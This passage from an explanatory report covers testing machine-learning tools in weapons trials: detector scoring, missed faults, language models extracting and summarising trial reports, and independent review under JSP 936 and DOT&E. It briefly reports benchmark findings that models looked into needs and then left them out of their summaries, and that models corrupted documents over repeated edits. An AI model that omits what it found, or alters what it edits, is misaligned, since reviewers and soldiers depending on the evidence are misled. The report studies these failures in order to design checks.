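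A scoring method called point adjustment made matters worse by giving a detector credit for a whole fault if it flags any one reading within it. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives the rationale that an operator alerted to one point could find the rest. But suppose a recording has 10,000 readings, 1,000 of them in one long fault, and software flags one reading in a hundred at random. It will almost certainly hit the fault at least once and receive credit for all 1,000 readings, while also flagging about 90 good ones. After adjustment, this random flagging scores 100 per cent recall and about 92 per cent precision.

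Researchers have since proposed better measures, but people can still exploit some of them by running a detector many times and reporting the best run. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested this with random scores on 250 recordings. Under affiliation F1, one of the newer measures, a single random run came within 10 per cent of the best real detector's score on 11 per cent of the recordings. The best of ten random runs did so on 60 per cent, and the best of 41 on 98 per cent. For measures based on the area under the precision-recall curve, the share stayed at 8 per cent or less. A test team should therefore ask how many runs a supplier made and, whatever the answer, test the detector on the team's own recordings.

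### Faults that raise no alarm

After the engineer has reviewed the 119 alarms, the team knows that 100 were false, but not that the detector missed a fault, because nobody opened the other 9,881 records. The people who run the detector will quickly hear complaints about false alarms, while a missed fault may stay hidden until a missile fails. A detector that stopped recognising sticking fins would appear to improve, since it would raise fewer alarms. Reviewers therefore need to check records that passed as well.

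Random checks of unflagged records are the obvious way to look for missed faults, but they are weak when faults are rare. If an engineer reads 300 of the 9,881 and finds no faults, the team can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the detector missed fewer than about 100. Ruling out five or more would require reading about 4,500 records, nearly half of the total. Even if the detector missed all 20 faults but kept producing its usual false alarms, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those faults less than half the time. Random checks are useful mainly because they can reveal a kind of fault nobody had thought of. Aguirre and Gerardi planned to have experts check a statistical subset of the images that the software accepted.

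A team can check a detector more quickly with seeded (planted) faults. A detector that really catches 95 per cent of such faults would miss three or more out of ten only about 1 per cent of the time, so three misses in ten are a good reason to stop using it. The team should plant the faults in copies of recordings and keep the list from the reviewers. It should also remove the copies before anyone analyses the trial, because otherwise an invented fault could count against a real missile. Using physical defects avoids the risk that a detector learns to spot marks left by editing the recordings. QinetiQ's samples, for example, included propellant with manufactured defects inside it. Seeded faults cover only the kinds that someone thought to plant, so a team also needs random checks.

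Real faults found later also provide evidence about the detector. If engineers strip down a missile after a trial and find a cracked fin bearing, they should check what score the detector gave the missile's telemetry and rerun the detector on similar recordings. They can do this only if the team has kept the raw data, including recordings that nobody found interesting at the time.

An engineer who dismisses an alarm should write down why, in enough detail for somebody else to check. For example, a reviewer can test "Camera 3 lost the missile for 0.2 seconds; cameras 1 and 2 show normal flight", but "sensor noise" is too vague. The entry should also give the detector's score, threshold and version. If forty such entries cite camera 3, the range needs to repair it. If the same explanation keeps appearing without evidence, reviewers may have stopped checking, which is one way that automation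 bias develops.

### When the alarm is about a trial result

An outlier is a result far from the others. It may come from a broken instrument, or it may be the most important result in the trial.

The launcher sight must start within ten seconds on at least 95 per cent of occasions. Suppose that it starts in about seven seconds in 59 of 60 trials and takes 14 seconds in the other, which the detector flags. If the team deletes the slow trial, it has 59 successes and no failures, which is just enough to meet the requirement at 95 per cent confidence. If the team keeps the trial, the sight fails, because the results support a reliability of only about 92 per cent. It would then need 93 trials in total, with no second failure, to pass.

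Detectors also make this kind of deletion one-sided. Engineers usually train them on successful trials, so failures tend to get higher anomaly scores than lucky successes. A missile that hits only because the target drove into its path may produce normal telemetry. A team that removed every flagged result would improve the weapon's record, even if no one intended to cheat.

No one should delete a trial result only because an anomaly-detection tool flagged it. As with a firing that contradicts a surrogate, the team needs evidence that would justify excluding the trial even if the result had been good, such as a log showing that the climate chamber door was open. The report should still list the excluded trial and the reason for excluding it, and analysts should show the reliability figure with and without that trial. Where possible, the team should repeat the trial.

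Removing odd records from training data is easier to justify than removing them from test data. Aguirre and Gerardi proposed removing training images that had questionable labels or were unusual, such as one with the alphabet running along the munition, and they expected this to reduce false alarms. But if the factory will keep producing such images, they should stay in the test data, or the detector's measured false-alarm rate will be too low.

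### Which controls are compulsory

JSP 936 does not specifically require any of these controls, but they are practical ways to meet the more general duties the ministry sets.

| Control | Nearest duty in JSP 936 | What remains good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks of unflagged records | Monitor performance at an appropriate rate (paragraph 180, must) | Sampling the records that passed |
| Seeded faults | Set performance targets and demonstrate them with confidence that matches the risk (paragraph 76, must) | Planting faults, especially once the detector is in use |
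| Retained raw data | Record where data came from and control the data that affect the AI's output (paragraphs 161 and 162, must) | Keeping every original recording for as long as anyone relies on the result |
| Written reasons for dismissing an alarm | Senior leaders keep evidence of their risk decisions (paragraph 87, must) | A reason for each alarm |
| No deletion on the tool's word alone | People stay in control of the system's effects and accountable for them (paragraph 125, must) | An explicit ban in the trial plan |

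A count of false alarms is not evidence of how many faults a detector misses. A trials unit that monitored a detector only by counting false alarms would satisfy a narrow reading of paragraph 180, but its monitoring would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 76 if it had set a target for missed faults.

Under American rules, nobody may change operational test data once the data authentication group has passed them, so a detector's alarm cannot justify deleting data later. The rule gives less protection while the group is still deciding which data to pass, and that is when a detector is likely to have the most influence. The group should therefore keep the recordings it rejects, with its reasons, where the test agency and DOT&E can examine them.

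## Document processing for test plans, reports and safety evidence

When testers leave a cold-weather firing out of the results, their written explanation can protect soldiers only if the people who accept the weapon read it. Such explanations are often scattered across hundreds of trial reports. Test organisations have begun to use language models to find and summarise them, and to draft new documents from them.

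A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, so a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that credible but incorrect output from generative AI may mislead people into poor decisions (paragraph 37). The likely errors depend on the task, as this table shows for the invented anti-tank missile.

| Task | Input | Output | Typical error |
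|---|---|---|---|
| Finding passages | A question and an archive of trial reports | Passages, or an answer that cites them | Misses the page with the limitation, or cites a report that does not exist |
| Extracting facts | A report and a list of fields to fill | Values with their units and conditions | Records a motor pressure of 1,800 psi as 1,800 kPa, about a seventh of the true value |
| Checking coverage | Requirements and extracted results | A list of requirements that lack evidence | Counts firings at −10 °C as evidence for −30 °C |
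| Drafting or summarising | Reports and instructions | A test plan, hazard analysis or summary | Keeps the hit rate but drops "not fired below −10 °C" |

Errors carry over from one task to the next. If a search misses the report on a failed cold firing, the failure is not extracted, the coverage check finds no contradiction, and the summary is wrong even if the model correctly summarised everything it received.

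### Searching trial reports

A keyword search for "cold" will miss a report that only mentions "−30 °C". Retrieval with a language model is meant to match meaning instead. Software first splits every report into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software stores the vectors with the text and page numbers.

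When an engineer asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector q. The software compares q with the vector p of each passage, often by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q · p means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results, and |q| and |p| are the vectors' lengths. For example, with two numbers per vector, a question at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against a passage at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.60 against one at (1, 0). Real vectors usually contain hundreds of numbers or more. The software gives the question and the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten of them, to the language model, which writes an answer that cites the passages' page numbers.

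Suppose an engineer asks how well the missile hits its target in the cold. The language model receives only the ten highest-ranked passages, which all discuss hit rates. Page 31 of one report contains the sentence "The conditioning chamber failed, so we cancelled serials 14 to 20". This passage mentions neither cold nor hits, so it ranks fourteenth and the model never receives it. The answer therefore omits the cancelled firings, although all its citations are correct.

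A search is more likely to miss something when an answer depends on several passages. If it has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of three necessary passages, and those chances are independent, it will find all three only 73 per cent of the time. A team can improve the odds by adding a keyword search, keeping tables together with their footnotes, and always asking a separate question about limitations. Many current models can read a whole report at once, so a single report needs no search step, but an archive of thousands still does.

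Some test communities already offer such a search. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Guidelines for Use* accompany an AI tool for searching the committee's database, and warn that the tool may fabricate sources and that its answers may be partial, obsolete or out of context. Obsolete answers are particularly dangerous in weapons testing because a superseded report can look just like the current one.

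AI research assistants that search on their own have similar problems. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) found that such agents either missed relevant papers or invented references. Invented references are much easier to detect than missed reports, because ordinary software can look up every cited report number in the archive's index, but a search that finds no report does not prove that none exists.

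### Extracting requirements and results

Extraction turns prose and tables into data that people can sort and use in calculations. Engineers first define the fields, such as temperature, range, shots and hits. Software then converts the pages into text, a language model fills in the fields, and other software converts units and checks the values.

Errors can arise before the language model receives the text. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) gives examples from clean pages. In one, a pressure value shifted by six orders of magnitude, and in another, a laboratory equipment list in a sidebar disappeared. Old scanned reports are harder to parse. In two of the scanned papers that Romanov and colleagues used, text recognition corrupted the exponents.

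Models now extract numbers very well but are less reliable at extracting the conditions those numbers apply to. Romanov and colleagues gave seven models 18 biology papers and an expert's instructions, and repeated each extraction five times. GPT-5.5 got 95.7 per cent of the fields right, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 91.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 90.6 per cent. Across all the models, the two main measured values were right at least 99 per cent of the time, but the type of protein preparation they belonged to was right only 80.7 per cent of the time. The equivalent error in a missile report would be to copy a hit rate correctly but attribute it to the wrong battery.

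Test conditions may be difficult to extract partly because authors often state them indirectly. Someone writing a trial report might put "as for serial 12" instead of repeating the temperature. *LitXBench* (2026), which tested models on scientific papers, found that they missed information given indirectly, although they did well when asked only for individual measurements.

Repeating an extraction can expose some errors. In Romanov and colleagues' experiment, 19.2 per cent of the extracted items were right in some runs and wrong in others, so disagreement between runs would flag many of them for a person to check. But 4.4 per cent were wrong in all five runs, and repetition does not expose an error that occurs every time. Comparing the outputs of different models is more informative, and it also exposed several mistakes in the human-made answer key.

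The published study closest to weapons testing is *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which two language models read Chinese records of vibration tests on a folded solar array. The extracted values fed directly into a calculation of where to reduce the shaking to avoid overloading the structure. A wrong limit could therefore affect an engineering decision without anyone noticing.

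The records held 224 facts. The language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash missed some list entries but never gave a wrong value. A second model, Qwen-plus, made a few errors of both kinds. When the team split the text into four parts and merged the results, Qwen-plus missed seven facts instead of one, which is a reason to be careful about splitting reports. A conventional program written for the original layout extracted everything correctly from it. After the team changed the layout, the program found only 6.7 per cent of the facts, while both language models still found them all.

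Wu and colleagues did not rely on the models' accuracy alone. They put six automatic checks between the extracted values and the calculation:

- The value must have an explicit unit, and the software never fills in a default.
- It must be physically plausible. For example, the response limit must be between one and 20 times the strongest input.
- A word-for-word quotation from the records must support it.
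- The other language model must extract the same value.
- It must agree with the measurement files.
- The test conditions must match those for which the team trained its predictive model, to within 2 per cent.

If a value used in the calculation failed a check, the calculation stopped. The check on quotations could be waived if the two models agreed. The checks stopped all 17 real and planted errors in the values that mattered. Without the checks, the calculation would have run with 16 of those errors. This is strong evidence for checking extracted values with ordinary software, though it comes from one test campaign and relies on an answer key that a coding agent helped prepare.

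The same checks would work for the missile. A plausibility check that accepts only motor pressures between 10,000 and 15,000 kPa would reject 1,800 kPa. But it would accept 12,000 kPa copied from the wrong firing, so the team would still need to check the quotation and the firing record.

### Checking that every requirement has evidence

A coverage check starts with a list of requirements and a table of extracted results. For each requirement, the tool searches for results that measure the right quantity, compares their test conditions with those required, and marks the requirement as covered, partly covered or lacking evidence. It should also report contradictions, such as shot counts of 20 and 22 in two reports on the same trial.

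A person should confirm the evidence for every safety requirement that the tool marks as covered, and also investigate the gaps it reports. If the tool wrongly reports a gap, an engineer spends a few minutes finding the evidence, but if it wrongly marks a requirement as covered, nobody may look at that requirement again.

Much of this work doesn't need a language model once the information is structured. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes research for DOT&E that turned a test master plan into linked data with formal definitions. Software could then check the plan for consistency and completeness and flag possible scheduling conflicts. The researchers proposed adding a language model only later, to translate people's questions into formal queries. This division is sensible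 because engineers can inspect a formal query, and it gives the same answer each time.

Even a perfect query can check only the requirements in the list. If an extraction tool misses the sentence requiring operation at −30 °C and no test covers that requirement, the coverage report will omit the gap and make coverage look more complete than it is. Before relying on the report, the team should compare the number of requirements in the list with the number in the contract.

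Contradictions in free text are harder to find, and a trials unit with classified reports may have to use a model small enough to run on its own server. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, found only about 19 per cent of the errors with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Larger and newer models should do better, but a unit that chooses a small model for security reasons cannot assume that large models' results apply to the model it uses.

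### Drafting and summarising

To draft a document, a user normally gives the model source reports, a template and instructions. The model writes a first version, and people revise it, often with the model's help. Summaries are produced in the same way, but they have to leave out most of the material, so a harmful omission is hard to tell from a reasonable one.

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts examined AI answers to questions about scientific papers. Subtle omissions could be as harmful as major ones because the answer still looked sufficiently informative. By contrast, six models in *ExtractBench* (2026) produced no valid output for seven long company filings. This failure wastes time but is fairly safe, because nobody would mistake a broken file for a complete report.

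A model may also find something and then not mention it. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests everyday digital work, separates deductions for needs a model never looked into from deductions for needs it looked into but did not report. GPT-6.1 Sol had 7.3 deductions of each kind per 100 task components. This suggests that a record of which pages a model opened is poor evidence of what its summary contains, although the benchmark did not test weapons reports.

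A summary can also put a correct number in the wrong place, so checking the numbers alone is not enough. Suppose that the missile hit 95 per cent of targets in mild weather and 70 per cent in the cold, and the summary swaps the two. A simple search would find no fault, because both numbers appear in the report. Wu and colleagues tested a checker that linked each number in a summary to its place in the results table. It caught all 30 swaps they planted in each summary, while a check that only looked for the numbers somewhere in the table missed them.

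Repeated editing by a language model can also corrupt a document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields. Even the best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had corrupted an average of about 25 per cent of the content after 20 interactions. If the damage built up evenly, that would be only about 1.4 per cent per interaction, which a busy editor could easily miss. Newer models may do better, but a test team can avoid most of the problem by using ordinary comparison software to list every change from the last approved version.

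### What test offices use now

The best-documented tool in a test office is the US Air Force's AI Flight Test Assistant. Cloys reports in *From weeks to minutes* that it drafts test plans, hazard analyses and technical reports from the documents engineers would normally consult. More than 800 people were trying it, and over 30 organisations were building their own workflows with it. *Jordan Conner*, a profile of the engineer who leads its development, reports that it also drafts test cards, the short instructions that crews follow during a flight.

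One operational tester used the assistant to write the measures for a trial, a job that had previously taken more than 20 hours. The first draft was ready in less than two hours, with under five minutes of initial human effort. The Air Force says that engineers must review and validate everything, but Cloys gives no error rate for the drafts. The measures determine what testers record, so if a draft omits cold-weather start-up time, for example, the trial may produce no data on it. Reviewers are more likely to notice such an omission if they list the essential measures before opening the draft.

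Public chatbots could accept only unclassified prompts, so participants in an earlier Air Force hackathon ran six open models in a closed environment, according to AFMC, the Air Force's materiel command. This let them give the models context about flight tests that included controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is still restricted.

The US Army's weapons engineers also use a language model as a knowledge base. *DEVCOM AC Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Systems Engineering (SE) Perspectives* (2025), a slide deck from the DEVCOM Armaments Center, describes AI as effective for administrative tasks but limited in technical analysis. Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence official quoted in Mitchell's *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (2026), took a similar view. He said that AI speeds up research and queries but that automated intelligence analysis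 "doesn't exist today". Both are users' judgements rather than measurements, and Damchik was not discussing test reports.

There may be many other uses that the public cannot see. The US Department of Defense is exempt from the rule requiring agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025).

### When drafting help becomes evidence handling

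JSP 936 excludes low-risk office tools (paragraph 11). One practical way to apply this exclusion is to ask whether an error in the tool's output could change a test, a result or a decision before anyone checks the source. The table applies that question to an ordinary office assistant. The answers are interpretations, not ministry rulings.

| Request | What an error could change | Likely position |
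|---|---|---|
| Shorten an email about accommodation at the range | Nothing about the weapon | Excluded |
| Suggest headings for a test plan | Very little, if the test lead writes the content | Excluded |
| Propose temperatures for the cold firings | Which conditions the team tests | Covered |
| Summarise firings for an acceptance panel | What the panel believes about the missile | Covered |
| List requirements without evidence | Whether anyone looks for a gap | Covered |

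Grammar corrections fall between low-risk and high-risk requests. If the assistant changes "condition the missile for at least 24 hours" to "condition the missile for up to 24 hours", the sentence is still grammatical, but crews may fire missiles that are not cold all the way through. The risk stays low if the author checks each change against the original, but accepting all the changes at once lets the assistant alter the test conditions.

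A user may start treating a summary made for finding documents as evidence without opening a different program or making a new request. For example, an engineer might ask for a rough summary to decide which report to read first, then paste it into a safety case two months later because the deadline is close. Teams could guard against this by marking such summaries "for finding documents only" and requiring a fresh check before anyone uses one as evidence.

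### Labels, alternative sources and funded research

The label "AI helped to produce this document" would meet the labelling duty in paragraph 40 but would be of little help to a reviewer, especially once most documents carry it. A more useful label would identify the model that drafted section 4, the reports it used, and the person who checked the figures against them. For high-risk products, the ministry also recommends recording the risk in the relevant risk register.

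Labels get lost when people copy text. If an engineer copies an AI-written table from a labelled trial report into a safety case, the safety case needs a label too, because AI helped produce it. Placing the label directly under the table makes it more likely that the engineer will copy both.

When AI in effect gives advice, the team should identify alternative sources of information and where they came from (paragraph 42). If a model summarises a test report, the range's firing log would be an alternative source. The log might show that the crew conditioned seven more missiles than the report mentions, which would prompt someone to ask what happened to them. A link to the summarised page helps a reader check the summary, but it is not really an alternative source because it leads to the same report.

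Researchers funded by the ministry should say clearly if they used AI to achieve their results, for example by having a language model conduct the analysis, and should assess and explain the risk to scientific rigour (paragraph 84). If a university used a language model to review 200 old reports on ageing rocket motors, its paper should name the model, and a good account of the risk would include how often the model missed a relevant result. Paragraph 84 applies less clearly to a routine acceptance trial, which is not normally research, but the general labelling duty still applies there.

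### Classified reports and combined facts

A model developed with classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data, and the team must consider whether combining the data calls for a higher classification (paragraph 168). A language model further trained on secret trial reports would therefore be classified secret or higher, even if nobody can extract a complete report from it.

The paragraph covers models, not the documents they generate. If an unclassified model uses a secret report only to answer a question, the team has not developed the model with that report. But the question, the answer, the stored passages and any conversation log may all contain secret information, and the ordinary security rules apply to them. Search-index vectors also derive from the reports, so a cautious team would protect the index as strictly as the most sensitive report in it.

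A summary can also be more sensitive than any of its sources. One report might list the battery type used in a batch of missiles, another might show that this battery weakens in the cold, and a delivery note might record which regiment received the batch. From all three, an enemy could work out which soldiers have unreliable missiles in winter. A language model can combine such facts in seconds when answering a harmless question. The software should therefore search only the passages that the user is allowed to read, and a person should classify the answer by what it reveals.

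The United States is now trying AI for security classification itself. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Small-scale use is due to start within six months. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the single authoritative reference for the department's original classification decisions. These are the first decisions that information needs protection, and specially designated officials have historically made them. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) described the system as being rolled out by late November.

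There is a good case for trying AI in document classification. The Air Force said that the manual process leads to high error rates and frequent over-classification, and that the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. In testing, over-classification can keep a fault report from the engineers who need it. But software that was 99.9 per cent accurate would still get about 140,000 pages of the backlog wrong. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that AI could misclassify information faster than people do, and that adversaries could piece together secrets from material released bit by bit.

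### Auditing 5,000 extractions

Suppose a team extracts 5,000 values from old trial reports. An engineer checks a random sample of 300 against the originals and finds no errors. This result limits how many of the 5,000 values are likely to be wrong, but it doesn't show that all of them are correct.

The formula for weapon trials without a failure also works here, and gives the 95 per cent upper limit on p, the share of values that are wrong:

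p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an engineer checks a sample of 300 of the 5,000 values and finds no errors, the team can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the values, or about 50, are wrong. Correcting for the sample's size relative to the whole lowers this limit to 48. A single error in the sample would raise it to about 1.6 per cent, or 79 values. These figures assume that the engineer spots every error in the sample. If the engineer overlooks one in ten, the limit after a sample with no detected errors is about 55 values.

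Fifty errors among the 5,000 values might be acceptable in a study of average hit rates, where most would make little difference, but not if one of them is the highest pressure ever measured in a launch motor. That error could make a dangerous motor look safe. Suppose 40 of the values are safety-critical and one of those is wrong. The sample contains 6 per cent of all the values, so it has a 94 per cent chance of missing that error.

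Checking every safety-critical value is often quick. At three minutes each, the 40 critical values take two hours, compared with 15 hours for the random sample and 250 hours for all the values. The engineer should read the original and write down the value before looking at the extracted one. People also have to choose which values are critical, because a tool that misread a pressure as a temperature could leave that value off the list.

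Neither check can reveal omissions, because both start from values that the tool extracted. If the reports contain 5,250 relevant facts and the tool correctly extracts 5,000, an engineer could check all 5,000 and find no errors, even though 250 facts are missing. In one set of results in *ArticleMiner* (2026), omissions made up 92 per cent of 1,721 extraction errors.

To estimate omissions, the team has to sample the source documents. It can choose pages at random, have an engineer list every relevant fact on them without seeing the output, and look for those facts in the extracted data. The pages should come from many reports and include appendices and poor scans. If the tool skips a page, it misses every fact on it, so 300 facts from ten pages are much weaker evidence than 300 facts from 200 pages. For safety evidence, someone should read the complete source, or at least every section that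 could contain a failure or a limitation.

Reading every report in full cannot reveal what test staff never wrote down. The vibration records used by Wu and colleagues did not identify which measurement points had a response limit, and all 36 of those entries existed only in the measurement files. A team that audits missile reports should therefore also compare the number of firings reported with the range log and the stock of missiles. If 22 missiles left the store and the reports describe 20 firings, someone needs to account for the other two.

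## Independent review and who can refuse the evidence

An engineer who finds that a trial report omits two firings may work for the manager who wants the missile accepted. Independent reviewers did not build the machine-learning tool and are not responsible for the programme's success. Their review protects the acceptance decision only if they can see the evidence and someone is required to act on their findings.

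### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer can be independent in some respects but not others. An engineer who had no part in building a missile's surrogate may spot mistakes that its builders have stopped noticing, but if the engineer and the builders share a line manager, an unwelcome finding could hurt the engineer's chances of promotion. A consultant from another company has a different manager but may want next year's contract. Even a reviewer with neither problem depends on the programme if it chooses which firings the reviewer sees.

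Independent reviewers probably know less about how the battery behaves in the cold than the people who designed it. A sensible arrangement is for the reviewers to question the designers and then write the finding themselves.

Six kinds of review can affect a test tool. Where no public rule settles a point, the table gives the usual arrangement.

| Review | What the reviewers examine | Whom they answer to | Do they see the tool's data? | Can they stop acceptance? |
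|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | Whether the tool meets its requirements | Usually the project, through a separate manager | Yes | No, they advise the risk owner |
| Safety audit | Whether the safety case is sound | Usually the project's safety committee | If the safety case relies on the tool | No, they advise |
| Ethics assurance | Whether the team has found and controlled possible harms | JSP 936 leaves this open | JSP 936 leaves this open | JSP 936 gives them no such power |
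| Legal review | Whether the weapon's use would be lawful | Government or military legal services | Only if they ask | Formally they advise, but a programme could hardly ignore a finding of illegality |
| Operational test authority | Whether the weapon works for its users | The head of the service or, for DOT&E, the Secretary of Defense | Yes | They can refuse a model or a test plan, but not the weapon |
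| Outside audit | Whether officials follow the rules and spend money well | Congress or Parliament | Seldom in technical detail | No, they recommend |

Verifiers examine the tool most directly, because they test it on data its builders have not used. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires verification data to be kept separate (paragraph 158), but mentions a separate verification team only when defining that data (paragraph 156). The wording therefore lets a small trials unit argue that it complies if one engineer builds a surrogate and then checks it on data from new firings. That would be a poor reading, because the ministry plainly had two teams in mind.

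Safety auditors learn about the tool only from the safety case. The team must include the AI's safety risks in that case (paragraph 191), so an auditor has good reason to ask how a surrogate produced its pressures for the launch motor. But the directive's safety paragraphs do not name an independent auditor for the evidence. An auditor who knows little about machine learning may also confirm that a validation report exists without noticing that it covers only new motors.

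Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it, including Britain, to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. A surrogate on a server is not a weapon and needs no such review, but the lawyers reviewing a missile may still be given the surrogate's predictions, for example of how far the missile strays from its target. Lawyers are not well placed to tell predictions from measurements, so the test team should label each figure as one or the other. In 2024, outside experts told the UK Ministry of Defence that future AI toolkits should include guidance on legal reviews of weapons (*MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2024).

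### Ethics assurance is a "should"

Paragraphs 99 to 106 of JSP 936 create the RAISO and the yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, and mostly concern each defence organisation as a whole. The organisation's executive board sends the statement to the Second Permanent Secretary (paragraph 99), and the RAISO must make sure that every AI project has suitable assurance (paragraph 101). The ministry's organisations differ too much for it to prescribe the other roles, so it leaves the RAISO to create them with clear responsibilities and competencies (paragraph 103).

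The evidence behind the statement must be auditable, but these paragraphs do not require anybody to audit it. A board reports on its own organisation, using information from its own staff, to a senior official who cannot check hundreds of projects. This is normal in a large department, but it means that a weak assessment of a surrogate could pass up the whole chain without an outsider reading it.

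Under paragraph 105, large projects, projects with significant ethical risk, and teams that regularly produce AI should have "at least an Ethics Manager and Independent Ethics Assurance mechanism". A trials unit that builds a new surrogate for each weapon would belong to the last group even if every surrogate were small. Because this is only a recommendation, the unit may consider it and decide that it cannot spare the people.

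The ministry does not explain what the mechanism consists of, whom the assurer reports to, or what happens if the assurer objects. The people in both roles should also check that the team has taken proper legal advice. For the missile's surrogate, a modest version might involve someone from another organisation spending two days reading the risk assessment and asking for proof that each control exists. For instance, if the assessment relies on a promise to restore cancelled firings, the assurer would ask to see the reserved missiles and the range booking.

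The duty to halt an AI system whose ethical risks are unacceptable (paragraph 91) is stronger, but the ministry does not state who gives the order. An ethics assurer who believed that a surrogate was making a dangerous motor look safe would have to persuade somebody else to act. A team can easily fix this by naming the person who can order a halt in its plan.

### What British practice looks like

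The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) described the RAISOs as "all in the foothills of this journey together". In its October 2025 report on their work, the ministry still called its implementation of responsible AI "formative". More than half of the organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training, and most had sought outside challenge while developing AI. A minority said they were not yet using AI.

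In some organisations, technical experts help the RAISO alongside their main jobs. The ministry reports that this has worked well for selected projects, and with so few experts available it may be the only option. But the experts' advice may not be independent in a small organisation, where the person who advises the RAISO on a surrogate could easily be the person who built it. The RAISOs wanted dedicated support teams, especially in the larger organisations.

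The report does not give the number of projects assessed, rated major, sent back or halted. Its closing summary refers to "the report's recommendations", but the public text does not list them. The report is therefore good evidence that the ministry has appointed people and started processes, but it offers little evidence that anyone has ever refused an AI tool. The underlying statements are annual, but there appears to be no 2026 edition of the report so far.

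The ministry also has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, set up in 2021 with members from universities, industry and civil society. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*, the panel is not a formal board and has no decision-making authority. Its members can criticise policy, but a test engineer cannot appeal to them about a particular surrogate.

They used that freedom in May 2024, when they warned that ethical risk assessments should not become a tick-box exercise. They also discussed weapons that the forces need urgently. One view was that a small country needs agile procurement to keep its advantage, and another was that it would be "questionable" to give up robustness and reliability for speed. Someone pointed out that hurried testing leaves people less able to say how predictable a system is, so they may need a more explainable system. This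 is a reasonable argument for choosing a simpler surrogate when time is short.

The panel's position then became less certain. The ministry describes it as meeting several times a year, but its eleventh meeting, on 3 December 2025, was its first since February. According to MOD's published minutes, the chief scientific adviser stood in as chair because the ministry's reorganisation had left the future chair unconfirmed. Members asked for more frequent meetings, and officials agreed to plan a regular schedule.

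### The American test director

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The Director's legal position is unusually strong. Under section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and must explain any dismissal to both houses of Congress. The Director and staff are independent of every official responsible for buying weapons, and the Director can take concerns directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's permission.

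The Director is also entitled to prompt access to all data on any model or simulation that the services propose to use in operational or live-fire testing, including its verification, validation and accreditation data. If the programme submits only a summary of how well its surrogate performed, the Director can therefore demand the firing data behind it. The right does not extend to developmental testing, where the Director may only give advice.

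Section 4171 of the U.S. Code gives the Director two powers before testing begins. A major programme's operational test cannot start until the Director has approved the test plan and its funding in writing. The funding check matters because the programme pays for its own test and could otherwise underfund it. The Director also decides how many of the new weapons the department must buy for the test. A programme manager who hopes to replace twenty missiles with predictions therefore needs the Director to agree to both the plan and the smaller purchase.

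Congress also barred any company that helped develop the missile from taking any part in setting the criteria for data collection, performance assessment or evaluation in the operational test. The manufacturer could presumably still supply a surrogate, but under this wording it could not help decide how large an error the testers will accept.

After the test, the Director can only give an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Once the congressional defence committees have received the Director's report, the department can go ahead with full-rate production even if the opinion is damning. It can also send the weapon to troops earlier, in which case the Director must report as soon as practicable. Under a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, missile programmes must also complete realistic lethality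 testing before they leave low-rate production.

### The cuts of 2025 and what followed

On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to cut its staff and remove functions that were redundant or not required by law. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on the armed services committees, described the results in a letter, relying largely on a GAO audit (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the budget fell by almost 80 per cent. According to the order, the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Warren and Norcross asked to see the analysis behind that figure.

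GAO's table of posts by area gives a total of 89 for May 2025, so it probably leaves out some of the 126. It still shows where the posts went and that some came back.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
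| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

An anti-tank missile would most likely belong to the land area, which lost the most posts and had regained only one by January. The four warfare areas had 62 posts before the cuts, about one for every four programmes on the oversight list. By January they had 28, about one for every six, even though the office had meanwhile removed 92 programmes from the list.

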